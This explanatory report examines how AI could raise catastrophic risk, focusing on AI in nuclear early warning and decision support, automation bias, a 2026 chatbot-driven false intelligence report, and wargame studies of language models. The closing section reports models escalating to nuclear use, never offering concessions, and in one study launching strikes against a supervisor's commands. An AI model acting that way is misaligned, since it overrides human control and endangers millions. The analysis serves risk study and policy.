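# How AI could contribute to nuclear war, climate damage and economic collapse

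## What counts as a global catastrophe and how AI could contribute to one

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human perception, judgement or language. Armed forces, banks and energy companies are adopting these systems, and people who study very large disasters want to know whether this could help cause one, such as nuclear war, climate damage or economic breakdown. These dangers are all older than AI. Two states could fight a nuclear war with the technology of 1970, and banks failed in waves long before computers existed, so much of the dispute is about how much AI adds to the risk.

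The dispute is also about time. "Near term" here means the years to about 2031, which is long enough for a general staff to give its officers AI software but too short to design and build a new class of missile submarine. For climate damage, the cut-off applies to causes, because emissions from these years will affect the planet for decades.

### Where a crisis becomes a global catastrophe

A US law passed in 2022, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The law sets no numerical threshold. The scholars Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had earlier suggested that an event that kills 10,000 people might fall short of a global catastrophe, while one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion qualifies.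 Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study military AI, set the minimum at one million deaths within at most several years and across several regions of the world. From here on, a global catastrophe means an event that kills at least millions of people, or does comparable damage, across several continents.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet the usual threshold for a global catastrophe does not seem meant for either. That threshold is tacitly limited to new and sudden events. Taken strictly, this would exclude a slowly warming climate, so the study also counts gradual harms, including a civilisation collapse that AI might cause by spreading through critical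 infrastructure. It defines collapse as a fairly rapid loss of social and political order, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments.

Extinction is a much stricter test than global catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer judged that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. A severe but recoverable crisis falls short of a global catastrophe. It hurts people in many countries, but governments, food supplies and payments keep working, and output recovers within a few years.

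A large nuclear war passes all of these thresholds except extinction. Willis and colleagues estimate that it could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and cause economic losses in the hundreds of trillions of dollars. Most of the indirect deaths would come from famine, if smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere, dimmed the sun for years and ruined harvests. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates of more than 2 billion deaths for a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion for one between Russia and the United States, as well as a forecast by Reisner and colleagues of less soot and a milder outcome. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, modellers largely agree that a great mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, and their main disagreement is about how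 much would get there. University scientists tend to expect a lot, while scientists at the US weapons laboratories tend to expect little. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027. The amount of soot affects how many people would starve, but the direct deaths alone would be enough to make the war a catastrophe.

Warming is a less clear case of global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues consider a rise of 2.0°C likely, and catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the whole world. They see potentially catastrophic outcomes above 4.0°C, with a probability below 1 percent.

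Economic cases are the hardest to classify. *The Great Recession vs. the Great Depression* (Aiginger, 2009) compares ten industrial countries in the two slumps. Between 1929 and 1932, their output fell by 10 percent on a simple average and by 15.8 percent when weighted by size, because the United States lost 27 percent. The ten countries produced about half of the world's output, so if output elsewhere had stayed flat, world output would have fallen by about 8 percent. Unemployment in the ten reached 20 percent, and the world took six years to recover the lost output. In 2009, world output fell by 1.8 percent, or 2.9 percent per person, according to the World Bank's *How deep will the COVID-19 recession be?* (2020).

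In 2009 the world economy, then worth roughly $60 trillion, shrank by 1.8 percent, or about $1 trillion. Outside recessions it has grown by 3.7 percent a year on average, so the shortfall against that path was nearer $3.3 trillion. A gap of that size passes $10 trillion if it lasts a little over three years. On the money test alone, 2009 might well qualify as a global catastrophe, which suggests that a dollar total is a poor test by itself. States kept functioning and people kept eating, so it makes more sense to class 2009 as a severe, recoverable crisis and to put the Depression close to the boundary. An economic catastrophe would have to go deeper or last longer than the Depression, or bring hunger and failing governments.

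A financial shock spreads because institutions owe each other money and own the same assets. When a large borrower fails, its lenders take losses and sell assets to raise cash. Those sales push prices down, causing losses for everyone else who holds the same assets, and some of them must then sell too. Banks that cannot tell who is in trouble stop lending even to healthy firms. The firms cancel orders and dismiss staff, the staff spend less, and falling imports spread the slump abroad. Systemic risk is the danger that one failure spreads in this way until the financial system stops serving the economy.

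The process can be quick. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and by early 2009 industrial production in the ten countries Aiginger studied had fallen 19 percent, compared with 12 percent in the first three quarters of the Depression. Output fell in all ten, whereas Japan's had held up in the 1930s. Aiginger tentatively suggests that the later slump stayed shallower because governments and central banks acted fast and partly together. A shock that moved faster than they could respond, or disabled the tools they used, could lead to a deeper slump.

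### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019, most AI analysts divided risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is intended harm, such as a political operative making a fake video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm caused by a system or user failing, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and crashing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out a large class of harms that arise from incentives and competition and that no single actor chose. They called these risks structural, and their clearest example concerns nuclear deterrence.

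Deterrence means preventing an attack by making its consequences unbearable for the attacker. During the Cold War, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to hold enough weapons that the other would never strike first, for fear of catastrophic retaliation. The threat works only if enough weapons survive a surprise attack to form what strategists call a second-strike force, for instance on submarines at sea or on launchers that keep moving. A government that expects to lose this force has a reason to fire early, while one that trusts it to survive can wait in a crisis and check an alarming report.

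AI, together with other new technologies, might let one state track the submarines and missiles that its rival relies on keeping hidden. Even if the rival's aims were purely defensive, it could then feel pressure to escalate before it was too late. War could follow even if nobody misused the software and it worked as intended, and the fighting itself might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. They used it to show that a search for a culprit or a faulty component would find neither.

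The remedy depends on the type. Prosecuting a forger or training an engineer changes one person's conduct. In a structural case, the danger stays about the same even if one of the people involved acts more wisely, and reducing it takes a coordinated change, such as a treaty. Real cases mix the types, though. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, it was an accident, but competition played a large part. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

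### What a language model can do as an agent

Much of the recent concern is about language models, which learn from text to answer questions in ordinary language. The best known are Claude, GPT and Gemini. A developer can turn a language model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and letting it work in a loop. The agent chooses a step, carries it out, reads the result and chooses the next step, often without a person approving each one.

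The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated in February that year that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure is already out of date. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete at least half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and has found that length growing quickly. Most of METR's tasks are software problems with answers that a grader can check, unlike a nuclear crisis or a bank run. An agent also needs people, or machines that somebody has connected to it, to affect the physical world.

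How far this goes by 2031 is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow because data or energy ran short, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

### Added risk and the arithmetic of scenarios

To ask what AI contributes is to compare two probabilities over the same period:

added risk = P(catastrophe with AI) − P(catastrophe without AI)

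AI's net contribution to risk can be negative. Software that exposes a false alarm makes war less likely, and an estimate has to subtract that benefit. Nobody can observe the world without AI, so any figure for the risk without it is a judgement. The underlying risk is also disputed. Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80 percent.

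Most published scenarios are chains of events, each of which must happen for the next to matter. The probability of the whole chain is a product:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Take a forged video of a president announcing a nuclear strike. The numbers below are invented, and only the multiplication is serious.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far |
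|---|---|---|
| Someone releases a convincing forgery before 2031 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| It appears during a crisis between nuclear powers | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| The rival government still believes it after checking its own sensors | 0.05 | 0.0135 |
| That government fires nuclear weapons | 0.1 | 0.00135 |
| The exchange grows until it kills millions | 0.5 | 0.000675 |

The answer is about 1 in 1,500. Adding detail makes the story easier to picture but cannot make it more probable.

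Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war on that scale, from all causes and over the same years, would be 5 percent without AI, and that AI raises it by a tenth, to 5.5 percent, because leaders take less time to think. The added half a percentage point is more than seven times the risk from the whole forged-video chain, even though its cause is less dramatic.

The multiplication can also give too low an answer. A government that already expects an attack is more likely both to believe the video and to fire, so treating the steps as independent will probably understate the risk. Even if any one chain is unlikely, the total risk can be much higher, since twenty separate chains at 1 in 1,500 each add up to about 1.3 percent.

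Errors also compound, as the National Academies note about the path from nuclear detonations to their effects on society, where each step adds uncertainty. If each of the last four numbers in the table could be half or double the value shown, the result ranges from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 90. With a range that wide, the exercise is more useful for finding the step that provides the most protection, here the government's check against its own sensors, than as a forecast.

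### Multiplier or bottleneck

There are two opposed starting points on this subject. Willis and colleagues take the first, that AI amplifies existing catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and climate change. On this view, AI need not produce any new weapon, because many institutions adopt it at about the same time and it speeds up what they do. The dangers are so large that even a small increase in them could add a lot of expected harm. It is unclear whether AI does increase them. Willis and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it.

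The other starting point is that software is seldom the main constraint. Missiles, power stations and weapons material take factories and years to produce, and large organisations change slowly. Maas and colleagues describe several obstacles to military AI: procurement procedures that suit technology companies badly, early systems too brittle for use in the field, and public failures that make commanders less enthusiastic. They cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expects most military uses to be in logistics and training rather than close to the battlefield. They also think swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because production limits and costs leave them uncompetitive with existing means of mass killing. Their chapter predates today's AI agents, but better models do not by themselves speed up defence procurement.

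Yet the same authors see a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe where AI and nuclear weapons intersect. One good reason to agree is that the warheads already exist, so a nuclear war could result from bad decisions alone. People base those decisions on information, which is what AI supplies. Finance is similar because trading is already electronic, although central banks can step in. The bottleneck argument is strongest for the climate, because extra emissions need fuel, and equipment to burn it, year after year.

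## AI in nuclear early warning and launch decisions

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold a nuclear launch. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the American version includes more than 200 separate systems, most of which also serve conventional forces. The president's order comes at the end of a long chain, and AI could affect any point in it.

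A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. Both countries keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing their land-based missiles before the incoming warheads can destroy them. To use that option, a government has to decide before the warheads arrive. If it instead absorbs the attack and retaliates with whatever survives, it may have hours or days to decide.

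### From the sensor to the order

The times that follow are approximate, and they assume a 30-minute flight towards the United States.

**Detection.** Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Ground radars detect the missile perhaps ten minutes later, when it has risen above their horizon. Militaries have used software for detection for decades. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) classes this software as rule-based AI, which identifies a launch and its path by fixed rules before human operators validate the result. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can check the program's behaviour in advance. A newer program called Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air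 and missile attack. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help next with telling warheads from decoys and filtering out false alarms.

Duty officers take two or three minutes to judge whether a warning signal is an attack, first on satellite data alone and again when the radars report. They want agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, because a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other. During this assessment, AI could flag anomalies or simulate what an enemy might be doing. A program that estimates for officers the probability that an attack is real remains speculative, at least on public evidence.

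**Conference.** If the officers cannot rule out an attack, they convene a telephone conference that draws in senior commanders and then the president, perhaps five to eight minutes after the launch. No public evidence shows that AI is used in these conferences today, but US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". This is usually called decision support, meaning software that gathers, ranks or summarises information and options for a person who decides. Language models would fit most naturally at this stage, so researchers have begun to test them in simulated crises.

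**Options.** The president then has perhaps five to ten minutes to choose among attack plans that officers wrote in advance. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to help update the target lists behind these plans, though they see this as secondary to its use in warning and decision support. Mishra and Reiner foresee systems that generate and compare several courses of action in seconds, but they are describing military planning in general.

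To order a launch, the US president proves his or her identity with a code, and officers send a short message to the crews of missile silos, submarines and aircraft. AI may eventually route these messages around damaged communication links. No government has announced that it would let AI order a launch, though the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system to retaliate if its leaders were killed.

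Experts disagree about how far the American plans have got. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. That is hard to reconcile with Strategic Command's statement the same year that there were opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI, since the warning system already uses rule-based software, which some people include in the term.

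Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories. But testing a model in a laboratory is very different from connecting it to a warning centre. According to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, an internal Pentagon memo suggested that the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas that included nuclear weapons and missile defence. Those uses could be anything from processing maintenance records to analysing warning data.

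Like the American system, Russia's is vast and decades old, was built to serve a single decision-maker, and processes sensor data automatically. It is much harder to tell whether the Russian system uses machine learning, because Russia publishes nothing like Strategic Command's yearly testimony and most of what outsiders write about Russian plans is inference.

China has a simpler system with less Cold War hardware to work around, and Saltini and colleagues argue that this lets it adopt new technology quickly. For most of its nuclear history, China planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, so it had less need to decide within minutes. The Pentagon believes China is now moving towards launch on warning. The security analysis company Recorded Future (2025) found Chinese military patent applications for generative AI that would process satellite images and write intelligence products.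 One application, from December 2024, proposed a military language model to support every phase of intelligence work. Patent applications are weak evidence of what an army has in service, and these concern intelligence in general, so any claim that China uses AI in missile warning is a guess.

### What one alarm is worth

Any warning system sometimes raises a false alarm, and how seriously to take an alarm depends on how rare real attacks are. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10 million, that the sensors detect 99.9 percent of real attacks, and that they raise a false alarm once in 100,000 days, or about once in 274 years. Over 10 million days, that makes about one true alarm and 100 false ones. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is about 1 percent:

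P(attack given alarm) = (0.0000001 × 0.999) / (0.0000001 × 0.999 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.0099

AI might make early warnings more reliable by reducing false alarms, whereas improving the detection rate would make little difference. Suppose that 10 million days bring one real attack and 100 false alarms. About 1 percent of alarms would be real, whether the sensors caught 99.9 percent of attacks or all of them. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that share to about 9 percent, which is a big improvement, although ten alarms in eleven would still be false.

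The result also depends on the chance of an attack that day, which might be 1 in 10,000 in a severe crisis instead of 1 in 10 million.

| Chance of attack that day | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 days | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million days | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 days | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million days | 99% |

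Leaders have to estimate the first column from intelligence, diplomacy and the news. If a false report convinces them that an ordinary day is a crisis day, they will treat an alarm as 91 percent likely to be real when the correct figure is 1 percent. AI could therefore contribute to a mistaken launch by helping to produce bad intelligence, even if it has no role in the sensors.

An alarm also does no harm unless somebody acts on it:

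risk of a mistaken launch = rate of false alarms × chance that people act on one

Suppose leaders would act on one false alarm in 1,000. With the original sensors, that would mean one mistaken launch in 100 million days. Cutting false alarms tenfold would reduce this to one in a billion days, provided that leaders stayed as sceptical as before. If they came to trust the sensors enough to act on one false alarm in 100, the risk would return to its original level. If they trusted the sensors even more than that, the risk would be higher than with the original sensors.

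Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, gives some reason to expect trust to grow. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a warning system that is right for years may therefore stop checking it. This evidence doesn't show that trust would grow tenfold, and nobody has measured its growth in missile warning.

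### The night of 26 September 1983

False alarms have happened much more often than once in 274 years. In 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a training program appeared on NORAD's live displays, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip generated false warnings of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked the sensors directly and found no sign of an attack.

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre outside Moscow when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Tensions were already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles,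 not five. He also did not much trust the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. The system had in fact misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) notes that people sometimes credit Petrov with saving the world. It is hard to say how close the world came to nuclear war, because officers above Petrov would still have had to assess the alarm and political leaders would have had to order a launch. But his reasons for doubting the alarm all came from outside the program that raised it. Modern software that combined satellite and radar data might not have raised an alarm that night, because the radars had detected nothing. If it had raised one anyway, with both sources merged into one confident rating, an officer in his place would have had fewer grounds to doubt it.

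### The Chinese ship in 2026

A recent case involved intelligence rather than missile warning. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, AI helped to produce a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

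*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst then wrote up this answer in the usual format for such reports, which made the error look like any other finished intelligence.

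The military began preparing an interception. Aircraft were already in the air and, according to two of CNN's four anonymous sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war".

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that its destination is also unknown. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The most important unknown is what made the officials look again. If the rules required them to examine the raw intelligence before any boarding, then a safeguard worked, though very late. If somebody just acted on a hunch, the US military was lucky. The remark about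 almost starting a war is one anonymous person's opinion.

In this case, one person asked the question and passed on the answer, others read the report, and others planned the operation, but for some time their involvement did not expose the error. It was found when people went back to the evidence behind the report. Human involvement seems to have helped only when people checked the evidence instead of just approving what they were given.

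It is much less clear that AI was essential to the mistake. In 1993 US intelligence wrongly concluded, without any chatbot, that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was taking chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. The incident did not lead to war. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a crisis-simulation programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thought AI made it much easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. The added risk from AI therefore depends on how often such errors occur and how convincing they look, and neither can be measured from a single incident. Known cases may also be unrepresentative, because an AI error that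 nobody catches may never be publicly identified as one.

The case is an imperfect guide to missile warning. Officials preparing to board a ship have time to recheck the file, while an officer assessing a launch has two or three minutes. But warning crews have a fixed procedure and independent sensors, whereas CNN found no single standard across the US military for verifying AI-generated information. The greater danger from a false report of this kind is probably that it would start or worsen a crisis between nuclear powers, rather than that it would trigger a launch directly.

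Elsewhere, checks have failed because the number of targets made it hard to give each one the scrutiny that saved the Chinese ship. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces struck 1,000 targets with the help of an AI command system called Maven. One was an elementary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Keating reports that the cause was probably outdated data in the system. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed it to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

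### Can training reduce automation bias?

Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, they included only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

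Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The survey randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

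The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Those percentages are out of all these rounds, including ones in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the study's statistical model predicts that 18.2 percent of the public and 8.3 percent of cadets would follow it, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 percent), while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 percent).

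This result is encouraging and fits the idea that training helps, but Kahn and colleagues say plainly that they cannot prove training is the cause. The experiment compared two groups of people who differ in many ways. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right against 52 percent for the public, who were close to guessing. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill. Familiarity with AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which is weak evidence against the idea that AI lessons made the difference. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT came out between them.

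Applying these results to generals facing a missile warning requires a further extrapolation, because the experiment tested 22-year-old cadets sorting aircraft. Each cadet got about nine pieces of advice in a few minutes from a source that was often wrong, so they could not develop the trust that years of accurate service produce. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which an operator misses a threat because the machine gave no warning.

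Research on civilians is less reassuring. Defense One (2026) reports a Wharton business school study in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". An aircraft classifier gives a one-word answer that a person can compare with a picture, whereas a language model gives a fluent argument, which is closer to what the officers in the ship case had.

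Too little trust in automated systems can also kill. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. In their experiment, both groups failed to switch answers after correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, although this measure counts everyone who kept their first answer, whatever the reason. Training people simply to distrust machines would therefore be a mistake.

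### Safer warning, or a filtered view

There is a serious case for using AI in early warning. Tired people under pressure make mistakes that software does not, and a program that compares hundreds of sensors at once might recognise within seconds that a training tape or a reflection from clouds is a false alarm. Faster processing could give a president twelve minutes to think instead of eight. Shanahan, who is wary of the technology, accepts that it could stabilise relations in some contexts by improving detection, making weapons more reliable and making arms-control treaties easier to verify.

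However, a human in the loop may see only what AI has already filtered. If software ranks the signals, drops those it classifies as noise and writes the summary, the officer can reject its conclusion but has little basis for doing so. Shanahan thinks nuclear decision-makers may not even know that AI has shaped the information they receive, because it can enter through ordinary intelligence work or conventional sensors far from the nuclear system. Hackers or forgers could also exploit this dependence on AI.

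Filtering can also weaken the rule that different kinds of sensor must agree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will give one on the same day only once in a million days. But if one program processes both feeds, a single fault in it could corrupt both. The rate of joint false alarms could then approach one day in 1,000, and the officer would still see two sources in agreement.

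No one has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test AI warning systems on simulations, missile tests and space launches. A system can perform well on all of these and still misjudge an unusual event in real use, as the Soviet satellite system did when it mistook sunlight for missile launches. Rule-based programs have this weakness too, but engineers can at least trace which rule produced the warning.

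Software that adds a warning flag while leaving the raw satellite and radar displays in place would probably make a mistaken launch less likely. Software that replaces those displays with a summary is riskier, and people will be most tempted to build it where there is the least time to decide. Shanahan recommends that US leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. Disclosure would not have corrected the report on the Chinese ship, but it would have given readers a reason to check it sooner. He judges that the dangers of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of removing people from them, are likely to outweigh the benefits.

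### Pledges of human control

Governments have concentrated on the last step, the order to use nuclear weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but the paper does not mention AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement brought in China, but it is not binding and has no means of verification. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made no comparable public pledge.

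Wider agreements have been weaker or have lacked the support of key states. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI by October 2024. A draft promised human control over nuclear decisions, but Shanahan points out that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Nearly 120 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

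In the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. Strategic Command has adopted the broader 2022 wording and promises a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president as well as for carrying out the order.

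The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise of human control to detection, assessment and intelligence, where AI is spreading. A ban on AI giving the order is easy to accept, because hardly anyone wants to hand over that power, but it leaves those earlier steps untouched, and none of these texts defines what human control would mean there. In the case of the Chinese ship, a human analyst approved the chatbot's answer and human officers acted on it, so a rule that only required a person at each step would have allowed the operation.

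## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

An officer who asks a language model for advice in a crisis needs to know what the model tends to recommend. Researchers can't study this in real nuclear crises, so they use wargames, simulated conflicts in which players choose moves and then deal with the results.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, described one of the first wargames with large language models (LLMs) as the players. The models led invented nations, and another model worked out the consequences of their moves, which ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. However, *AI Researchers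 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful moves outnumbered escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear moves were rare. The paper also describes a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The results were similar. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and in some cases models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands.

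Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simulated US-China crisis that national security experts had also played. Nuclear weapons were not among the options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

### A tournament of 21 games

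*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) followed with a much more detailed experiment, which set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads (1,944 against 347), and the other had the larger army.

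On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and an action, which could differ from the signal, so models could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's signal or action for that turn before choosing its own.

The 30 possible actions formed a ladder, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The rungs ran from complete surrender, through diplomatic protest and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each rung had a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only verbal descriptions. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game.

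Payne also added accidents. Any action at or above the first nuclear rung, which was to announce that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

The table gives the share of games that reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, while strategic attacks here target cities.

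| Highest level reached, at least | By either side | By Claude | By Gemini | By GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95 percent figure that made headlines may somewhat overstate the share of games with an actual nuclear strike, because Payne counts every action scored at 450 or above as tactical use, and two of the rungs in that range are threats against cities. The figure is also a share of games rather than of actions. A critique on an internet forum, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or anything higher in at most 11 percent of its actions.

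The bottom row covers three games, and only one of those attacks was deliberate. Gemini chose it on turn 4 of a scenario in which each side expected the other to strike first. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung and an accident raised its move to the top one. The objection in the forum critique is that accidents in this game can only escalate the conflict, and that Payne's totals count them as if the models had chosen them. The complaint about the totals is fair, though Payne states in the text that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war.

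Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Losing models sometimes fought less hard, but they did not offer the other side anything. After one side took nuclear action at the tactical level or above, the other de-escalated only 18 percent of the time.

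Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models' instructions prompted them to consider telling the opponent, but none did, and the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. In a real crisis, a telephone call between the two capitals might correct that mistake.

### What a deadline changed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight of its deadline games but in only one of its six open-ended games. Against the other two models, it lost every open-ended game, mostly by holding back while they advanced, but won 75 percent of the games with a deadline. When it played itself without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude's behaviour changed much less. It escalated to threats against cities with or without a deadline,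 and never went further.

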